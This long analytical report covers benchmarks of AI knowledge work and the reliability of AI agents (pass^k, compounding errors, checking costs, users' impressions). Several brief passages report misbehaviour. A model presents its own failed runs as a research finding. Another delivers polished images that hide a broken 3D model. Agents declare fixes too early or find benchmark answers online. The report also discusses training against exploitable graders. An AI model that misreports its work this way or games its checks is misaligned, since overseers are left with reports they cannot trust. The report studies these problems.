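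A typical GDPval task is to write a price quote for a medical equipment maker's prospective client, using a spreadsheet of prices and some standards available on the web. In one Remote Labor Index project, a freelancer spent 60 hours building a 3D model of a set of earbuds from photographs and producing five animations of the earbuds' features. Freelancers had done the index's projects for real clients on Upwork, at an average price of $600, so the benchmark's designers did not have to imagine what a client might want. But they kept only projects whose results people could judge by eye or ear, so the index leans heavily towards design, video and audio compared with remote work in general.

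The average of 29 hours comes from the freelancers' own estimates, though these correlate well with what they earned. The median is only 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *AI打工大排行* (2026), so a minority of very long projects pulls the average up. Long projects are not necessarily harder for a model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success rates did not fall as the hours a person needed rose. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

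Graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval combines the 60% of tasks where graders preferred the model's version with the 14% where they called it a tie. Comparing the two versions is close to the choice a client makes, but Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how the graders decide. They may judge as a paying customer would, or they may judge by surface polish. APEX-Agents avoids this problem by having a model check for specific facts, which makes its grading more consistent but does not test whether a law firm partner would sign the memo.

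APEX-Agents arguably provides a more realistic working environment than GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. For example, a model that has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law must find the relevant documents in a file system that also contains material about an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws. The other two benchmarks provide exactly the files the task requires, which is normal for a freelancer but unusual in an office. On all three, the model gets its instructions once and delivers once. It can't ask the client what they meant, and nobody tells it about relevant history, such as a similar attempt last year that the company disliked. Brand and Burnham therefore expect rising scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking. They don't think even a saturated score would show that a model can do the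 whole job.

### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%

The Remote Labor Index has the strictest pass mark of the three and has changed the most. Its main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

| Date | Leading system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
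| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

News reports in July gave Fable 5 a success rate of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That rate means 35 successes, and it would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The benchmark's makers now give 15.8%, which is the rate they would get if they had since graded those 22 and accepted three.

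The harness changed along with the models, so the series doesn't measure the models alone. In the first round, the makers' own harnesses gave each model one hour per project and little of the software it needed. By July, Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' coding harnesses, with an added tool for operating graphical programs. Each project had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

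These changes can hardly explain most of the rise, though it is unclear how much they contributed. The makers had already installed more software and lengthened the time limit when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 4%. In July, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had the new tools and the critic, and they scored 8.3% and 6.3%. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same harness, though with three times the budget.

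The November figure comes from Anthropic's own table, which lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. Fable 5.1 is only two points above Fable 5's July result, which suggests that no new setup had raised every model's score since then. Fable 5.2's gain of 23 points over Fable 5.1 on 240 projects is far too large to be luck, so unless Anthropic ran the two versions differently, Fable 5.2 is much better at this kind of work.

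The makers also tested whether an AI judge could replace human evaluators. The judge opens both sets of files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the model's version. They tuned its strictness on four older systems, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%, and then applied it to two models it had never graded. It gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it exaggerated the two newer models' improvement over the 3.3% rate by a factor of three to five.

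One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can miss a fault. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model that the picture did not show. To catch the mismatch, an evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and today's agents are poor at that kind of computer use. An AI judge is therefore most likely to miss a fault when the model under test has learned to make its work look finished.

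### Epoch AI's own work

Most employees work from less explicit instructions than a freelance brief, which is written for a stranger. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a February 2026 trial on this less specified kind of work. A researcher, Anson Ho, picked tasks from his own regular work and gave them to the best agents available, which failed all of them. Ho proposed repeating such tests as models improve, and forecast a different result by the end of the decade.

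Hong and colleagues expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. The tasks include designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects, and the model has to gather the context it needs. Graders use a rubric that lists what they would expect from a human employee, and a model's score is the share of items its work satisfies. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

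A score of 65% is a failure by Epoch AI's standards, and an employee who submitted any of these pieces of work would have been asked to revise it. Someone would still have to find out which third of the requirements the model missed and fix the work, which can take much of the time the model saved. The score also doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to automating the job, because the requirements they meet may be the easy ones. For example, the models came up with promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

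The most serious mistakes were in judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and a colleague who read only the write-up might have believed it. On another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart so crowded that it communicated very little. The company's designer had made a clean and simple one.

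Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because models had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make one that the staff will accept on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is the clearest case in these tests of a model becoming good enough to change how its users work. Removing the task also makes the average score harder to interpret. If Epoch AI drops each task that models master, the score covers only the tasks they haven't mastered, and it may stay around 65% while models take over more of the job.

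Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's November follow-up, even though Fable 5.2 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index. A large gain on one measure of acceptable work therefore does not guarantee acceptable work elsewhere.

### Why the gap may persist

Across Epoch AI's tasks, models did better where the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. One likely cause is how laboratories train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that scored well. With so many attempts to score, the grader has to be fast and cheap. It also has to be accurate, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards.

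Verifiable tasks suit this method. A program can confirm within minutes that code passes its tests or that a mathematical answer is correct. It can't check whether a maintainer will want to look after that code for years, and the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's maintainer study also fits this explanation. The models had learned to make tests pass and did so, but many of the maintainers' objections were about code quality, which the tests do not cover.

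A laboratory could try to avoid the problem by training its models against an AI judge. The Remote Labor Index shows the risk. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file would have rewarded GPT-5.5 for its fake bathroom, and more training against such a judge would produce better fakes. Human graders would catch more of them, but they are slow and expensive.

METR has begun to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the results of two of the tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.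 In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither task has an answer that a program can look up. A good evaluation has to measure something people care about, be hard to cheat on and stay useful when the next model comes out, and experienced researchers often get this wrong. The small number of tasks and the reliance on one organisation's staff as judges limit how far the result generalises, but it agrees with other evidence from the same period. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early "No", based on a separate test called InnovationEval. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

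OpenAI's comparison is limited as evidence about checking because its employees' tasks were harder as well as less verifiable, and either difference could have lowered the scores. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Missing context could also explain the gap, since employees know a great deal about a company that no prompt contains. But missing context can't explain everything, because Fable 5.1 had Epoch AI's own charts available and still misjudged how much to put in a new one.

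### Whether the gap is closing fast

Taken alone, the Remote Labor Index results suggest that this problem may be temporary. In thirteen months, the share of projects on which the best system matched a professional rose from 2.5% to 40%. Fable 5.2 also scored nearly 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 2.0. Models have improved on METR's judgement tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its researchers to use.

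Acceptance rates can also be expected to jump suddenly, because one missed requirement can make work unacceptable. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, a client will accept it only if it meets all of them, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the client accepts about 1% of the work. At 90% the client accepts 35%, and at 97%, 74%. Real requirements are not independent, but the general pattern holds. A model can improve for a long time while clients still reject almost all of its work, then become useful over a few releases. A possible example is in Anthropic's table, where Fable 5.2 is 23 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index but less than 5 points ahead on the rubric of AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work.

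Scores on newer, harder tests are also rising. The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 1 November 2026, with 206 tasks from fields where it expects frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that the best score rose from 12% on release day, for Opus 5.5, to 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra within the month. With so few tasks, a rise of 7 points is only about twice its standard error. Two laboratories also released new top models that month, so multiplying the gain by twelve would give a misleading yearly rate. Still, both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 (16.4%), beat the old record even though their safety filters blocked some of the work.

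GDPx also shows why a fast rise on one test doesn't establish that models' work is acceptable. The best score on GDPval had reached 74% by February 2026, but in late November the best score on GDPx, a new set of expert tasks, was below 20%. Test makers look for work that models can't yet do, so a new benchmark will nearly always make the gap between models and experts seem wide again. Older benchmarks can make it seem too narrow. Laboratories now quote the Remote Labor Index in their announcements, which gives them a reason to train for freelance design projects in particular. Its makers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, which protects against memorised answers but not against practice on similar work.

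Acceptance rates can rise without closing the gap between automatic scores and human verdicts. Tracking that gap requires both measures on the same work, across successive generations of models. METR's maintainer study provides this for code, but its newest model dates from September 2025. For freelance projects, the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index can be compared with human verdicts up to mid-2026. There, a gap appeared with the newer models, though the makers had tuned the judge to agree with people on the older ones. Nobody has published such a comparison for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

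On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the score and the share of solutions maintainers would accept will probably narrow in any case, because the score is already near its maximum while the acceptance rate can still rise a lot. For tasks with no automatic check, even the direction of the trend is harder to establish. Matt Putz, a contributor to METR's November report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to determine.

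## Why a high average score can coexist with unreliable daily use

An acceptance rate is an average over many tasks, and someone who gives a model the same kind of job every morning needs to know more than the average. Two models could both score 90% if model A always solved the same nine tasks in ten and always failed the tenth, while model B had a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. After a few weeks, A's users would know which jobs to do themselves, but B's users couldn't learn this because any job may fail on any day. The models differ in reliability, which is how consistently a model succeeds across repeated attempts, small changes of input and long tasks. A score based on one attempt per task can't show this difference.

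### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts do reveal it, through the gap between pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. For model B, pass@8 is almost exactly 100% and pass^8 is 43%. For model A, both are 90% for any k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work where an agent must handle the same request correctly every time.

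To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times, count the successes, and calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain no failures. Suppose a model succeeds in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and 5 of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

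Raising a benchmark's overall average to a power is also a wrong way to estimate the share of all-success results, as three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 illustrate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses families of four similar versions of elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *OpenGameEval* (2026) covers programming in a game engine, and *E-Bench* (2026) covers product tasks that take several steps and tools. The last column below gives the share of all-success results that the average would imply if every task were equally hard and attempts were independent.

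| Tasks | Model | Attempts | Average success | At least one success | All successes | All successes, if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary questions | Top five models | 16 (4 per version) | 96–98% | 100% | 85.8% | about 61% |
| Game engine | Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 65.5% | 80.4% | 48.8% | 12% |
| Product tools | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 40% |

The models succeeded on every attempt at a task far more often than the last column implies, because their failures cluster on particular tasks, as model A's do. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking for this gap before treating repeated runs as independent. But the models also resemble model B, since on almost a third of the game-engine tasks, five attempts by Fable 5 would produce both successes and failures.

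Models make mistakes on the elementary questions more often than on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. People also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original versions correctly.

The best model can depend on whether a user needs a task solved once or every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores, 67.3% and 63.7%. Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once (47 against 36), but Astra solved more in all five runs (15 against 9). Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who can run a task several times and pick out a correct solution. Someone who needs the same job to work every time has some reason to prefer Astra, though a difference of six tasks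 may be luck.

### How small error rates compound

Long tasks create a similar problem within a single attempt, since one wrong step can spoil the result. If all n steps must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^n. With a 95% success rate per step, a model completes a 20-step task 36% of the time.

A model has even odds of completing n steps when p^n = 0.5, or n = ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its success rate per step. At 99% per step this is about 69 steps, and at 99.5% about 138. The half-point gain halves the failure rate, so the model gets about twice as far before it fails. On a benchmark of 500 single steps, half a point is about the size of the score's standard error, so the score could easily fail to show an improvement that people with long tasks would notice at once. For a 90% chance of success, their tasks still have to be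 short, at most about 10 steps at 99% and 21 at 99.5%.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to METR's data on how success falls with task length. Ord's model uses minutes instead of steps. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent has the same chance of failing, regardless of how far it has already got. If T is the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

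If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, the longest task it can complete with success rate s is predicted to be T × ln s / ln 0.5. That is 0.32T for 80% success, 0.15T for 90% and about 0.014T for 99%. If T is ten hours, the predicted limit is a little over three hours for 80% success and under nine minutes for 99%. An agent reported to handle ten-hour tasks can therefore be too unreliable for a user who needs 99% success on a ten-minute job.

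Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results for six agents roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter, but he did not test the fit formally. METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. That is a ratio of 0.25, which is consistent with the 0.32 Ord's model predicts, given the noise in the data. The two curves also gave similar time horizons in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses mathematical problems instead of METR's tasks.

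### Where the constant failure rate breaks down

Agents can sometimes correct a mistake before it makes them fail a task. For example, an agent might run its code, see it crash and fix the bug. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects half of its mistakes, its failure rate is 0.5% per step, and it has an even chance of completing 138 steps instead of 69. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord notes that the human data also pool people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

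In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis that had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. The success rate on a task of length t becomes 0.5^((t/T)^a), where T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If a is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of a were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with a constant rate, these values predict more success on tasks longer than T and less on shorter ones. With a = 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks reaches 80% on tasks of an hour and a half, and 99% only on tasks of about half a minute.

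The half-minute estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better, and Ord reports that it puts the 99% limit about twenty times higher. The two curves agree in the middle of the range, where most of the data are, but diverge at high success rates. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, but Ord calls the limits at that level "deeply uncertain".

An agent's failure rate may only appear to fall during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most attempts on hard tasks have failed, so most of the remaining attempts are on easy ones and the average risk is down to 2.2%, even though no agent has become more reliable. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and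 *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot rule it out.

If an AI model failed at a constant rate and all tasks were equally hard, the task length at which it had a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs would be a quarter of the length at which it had a 50% chance of succeeding on one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run length was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, so repeated runs of the same task agree with each other more than they would under those conditions. Zhao's own analysis of the repeated runs found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, though this result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm.

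One of those assumptions is that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which a program could check every step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each. It got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only in 573 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. A second small model showed an even larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level for short chains.

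The experiment used small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for frontier agents. Still, it suggests that breaking up a long job can make each step easier as well as reducing the number of steps in each task. Whoever breaks up the job has to check each intermediate result before passing it on.

### Whether reliability has risen as fast as accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made the broadest attempt to follow reliability across model releases. The group, at Princeton, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define four dimensions:

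- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it repeats a task, by similar actions and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data arrive in another format or a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules of the task, and how much harm that does.

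The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other airline tasks because they contained errors. Each agent did each task five times. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, made a fifth of the tool calls fail and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

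Accuracy rose steadily across releases, but the overall reliability score, an average of the first three dimensions, rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the customer service tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some became less accurate when the researchers reworded a request.

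Part of the difference between the two trends comes from how the group scores reliability. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1 and four score 0.36, but five failures also score 1. The least accurate agent in the tracker, with 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80 on this measure, and the agent with the highest overall reliability, with 74.6% accuracy, scores 0.83. A user who switched from the first agent to the second would see far fewer failures, even though the consistency scores are almost equal. Robustness also has little room to rise, since no agent scores below 0.84. The flat reliability trend means that the remaining failures are nearly as hard to anticipate as before.

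The results on confidence support this reading. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. They are not clearly better at discrimination, which means giving successful tasks higher confidence than failed ones. A discrimination score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent with the highest accuracy in the tracker, 80%, scores only 0.54, so its confidence roughly reflects how often it fails but gives almost no indication of which tasks it will fail. Discrimination has improved on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

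The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models predate the autumn 2026 releases. The group had to correct its preprint because a formula error had given a consistency of zero to every task with mixed results, and some agents had found GAIA's answers in their own files or online. The main finding held after both corrections.

A later test found agents less robust than the high scores suggested. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions that contain everyday hazards. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were present, nearly twice the drop of the five weakest. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on the versions with hazards. Rabanser and colleagues had warned that the disturbances they tested were only a sample of what agents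 meet in practice, and the hazards in the later test were evidently harsher.

Most of the loss came from tasks the models failed on every attempt, rather than on only some attempts, so running them again would have helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of the hazardous tasks at least once in four tries, compared with 93% of the clean tasks on a single try. Some of what users experience as unreliability may therefore be a consistent inability to handle messy conditions that benchmarks leave out.

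### Undetected errors and the cost of checking

A failure does more harm when nobody notices it. When a program crashes or an agent gives up, the user loses some time and tries something else. An undetected error goes into a report or a product, other work builds on it, and someone may have to undo that work later. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, for example, an agent presented failed runs as a research finding.

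Agents that report success too readily make hard-to-notice errors more common. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests how well agents resolve technical incidents, sorts their failures by type. Claude Fable 5.1 declared the problem fixed too early or made a fix that did not last in 58% of its failures, and it never declared a fix in 5%. For GPT-6 Astra, the shares were 45% and 32%, so more of its failures would have been obvious to the person waiting for the repair.

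Checking reveals errors that would otherwise go undetected, but it takes time. Suppose a job would take a person H minutes, checking the model's version takes C minutes, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the person checks everything, catches every error and redoes the failed jobs by hand, the average time per job is C + (1 − p)H minutes, ignoring the time needed to write instructions. Using the model therefore saves time when p is greater than C/H.

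For an hour-long job that takes 15 minutes to check, the model saves time if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. The break-even point rises to 75% if checking takes 45 minutes, and to 95% if it takes 57. A 40% success rate can therefore be useful for finding a document that is easy to recognise, while 90% is not enough for an analysis that the checker nearly has to repeat.

Now suppose that an unnoticed error costs ten hours to put right. The average cost of each hour-long job, including the cost of errors, would be:

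| Success rate | Minutes if the user checks everything | Minutes if the user checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 | 60 |
| 95% | 18 | 30 |
| 98% | 16 | 12 |
| 99% | 16 | 6 |

At a 90% success rate, using the model without checking saves no time overall, because the errors in one job out of ten lose as much time as the model saves. Checking is the better choice until the success rate passes about 97%. An improvement from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures but saves a careful user only three minutes per job, so that user might reasonably report that a new model feels much the same. The user saves much more time once they can stop checking. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the model has passed the threshold, they would need a little over 100 jobs in a row without a failure.

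In practice, checks miss some errors. If the 15-minute check catches only 80% of them, the average time spent at a 90% success rate rises from 21 minutes to about 32. The alternatives to rereading finished work have weaknesses too. If a model's confidence reliably separated its right answers from its wrong ones, users could check only the low-confidence jobs, but an agent with a discrimination score of 0.54 offers almost no help with this. Users can also run a task twice and compare the answers. This catches random slips but not errors that repeat in every run. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, counts separately the cases in which every run gives the same wrong verdict.

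Automatic checks make the most difference to whether an unreliable model is useful. If a program can test the result reliably and at almost no cost, the user can let the model try until it succeeds, and pass@k is the relevant measure. This may partly explain why programmers could make good use of agents early on. Without such a check, the first attempt has to be right. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish assistants, whose work a person reviews before it takes effect, from agents that act unattended. A 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be fine for an assistant but unacceptable for an unattended agent.

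Even when failures are easy to spot, they can be expensive on long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the cost per success, including failed attempts, recovery and review. The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* combines this idea with Ord's constant failure rate. The cost of human work grows in proportion to task length, but the agent's cost per success grows exponentially because longer tasks need more attempts.

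If one attempt costs a tenth of what a person would charge and checking is free, the agent is cheaper as long as it needs fewer than ten attempts on average. Under Ord's model, this holds for tasks up to 3.3T long. Cutting the price of an attempt by another factor of ten would only raise the limit to 6.6T, as would doubling T. The exact limits depend on a constant failure rate, an assumption Ord no longer defends. A user who can split the job and check each part can also go well beyond them.

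## How users judge a model and how well their judgement holds up

Users try a new model on a handful of tasks, compare it with the one they used last week and form an opinion, often within a day. Many call this vibe-testing. Few calculate a success rate or a break-even point for checking. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about vibe-testing and collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums and video reviews. Of the volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. Nearly all worked in AI or another technical field, so the figures may not hold for users in general.

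### How an impression forms

The volunteers mostly tested models on tasks from their own work and compared the answers side by side. When asked how they judged an answer, 92% picked correctness, 59% picked clarity and 41% picked how well it fitted their way of working. Two people can therefore prefer different models even when they agree that both answers are correct.

Itzhak and colleagues tried to reproduce this with software. They took 200 short programming problems, had a model rewrite them to suit four imagined users, and had other models judge the answers from each user's point of view. On the original problems, the models judging as a beginner chose GPT-5.1 over the older GPT-4o in only 9% of comparisons. They chose it in 94% when the problems were rewritten for a beginner, and in 8% when the problems were reworded neutrally. No real beginners took part, so it is unclear how often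 people's preferences reverse like this.

A handful of tasks is also a very small sample. Suppose the old model succeeds on half of a user's tasks and the new one on three quarters, a large improvement. If the user gives both the same five tasks and the results are independent, the new model will do no better than the old one about 30% of the time, and worse about 12% of the time. The choice of tasks can mislead too. A user who gives the new model only tasks that the old one has just failed will see it solve some of them even if the models are equally good, because the old model would also have solved some on a second try.

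Ruthenis (2025) argued in *A Bear Case* that a laboratory can easily make a model feel smarter by giving it a better personality, and guessed that this explained most of the affection for the October 2024 version of Claude. Valentine's security company, which counted bugs, had seen only a minor gain from that version. Ruthenis added that users often do part of the work themselves. In a brainstorming session, for example, the user picks out the good ideas, pursues them and credits the model with the result. Ruthenis had also been misled by reports from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which seemed dense and intelligent until closer reading showed how much of them was filler.

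One reader admitted to being swayed by clever-sounding answers, but replied that someone who returns to the same demanding job with every new model is much harder to fool. Ruthenis largely accepted this, and said the complaint was about immediate reactions to how a new model talks. Another reader said that people get better at using models over time and may mistake their own progress for the model's.

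Speed, price and usage limits also affect users' opinions. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) describes running out of allowance on Anthropic's Max plan, which let Fable models use at most half of the weekly limit. Astra in Codex felt "close to unlimited" by comparison. Jozefiak attributed about half of this difference to OpenAI's plan and half to Astra needing fewer tokens for the same job. A subscriber who has to ration one model but can use another freely will find the second more useful, even if it is less capable.

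The harness can make an even bigger difference. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a round-up of reactions to the launch, reports that Astra scored about 63% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in the organisers' standard harness and 99% in a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

### Why one release can seem both large and small

Even a careful user with plenty of tasks may see no gain from a better model, because the change in success rate depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose a new model triples the odds of success (successes per failure) on every task. A success rate of 50% rises to 75%, which anyone would notice. A rate of 98% rises to 99.3%, which is one fewer failure in about 75 tasks. A rate of 2% rises to about 6%, and the user still regards the job as beyond the model.

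All three users would be describing the same improvement correctly. The reader who replied to Ruthenis had the impression of very rapid progress in 2025, when others saw little. The reader's explanation was that the models were already good enough for many everyday tasks, but the reader's own work was close to the limit of what they could do.

In November 2026, users of the social network X were criticising GPT-6.2 Astra and praising Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which some called the best model in the world. On GDPx, the set of expert tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Neon came sixth with 10.1%, about half of Astra's score. Kan and colleagues explain the online opinions in much the same way, arguing that most influencers do not work on problems hard enough to separate the top models, so they judge a model by how pleasant it is to work with. Kan and colleagues themselves found OpenAI's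 newest models "extremely unpleasant".

The two scores differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. That doesn't prove the influencers wrong, because few of them work in the specialised fields that GDPx covers. SemiAnalysis itself called GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering in its headline, so programmers who disliked the model may have been reporting a real weakness. It is also sensible to choose the more pleasant of two models that can both do a job.

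### Reviews of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Reviewers who tried both in the same week reached different verdicts.

The newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra and put more than 20 billion tokens through it. Its reviewers called Astra one of a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers, able to choose and train other models, debug whole systems and manage 20 to 50 agents at once. They put the cost of running one agent at about $6 an hour. Jozefiak, whose own agent runs entirely on Anthropic's models, called Astra "a level above". The media company Every was more divided. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, Parrott reports that a colleague mistook Astra's first draft of the review for Parrott's own work. But Fable 5.1 still did better on complicated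 apps, and Astra tended to add text and interface elements that the task didn't need, such as a guided-breathing exercise when one tester asked for a cosy island.

The reviewers agree more about particular tasks than about which model is better. Every and Jozefiak both singled out Astra's ability to operate a computer through its screen, and OpenAI also reports a gain there. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for this skill, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. A person watching Astra work would probably notice the time saved before the additional successes, which amount to about seven in a hundred tasks.

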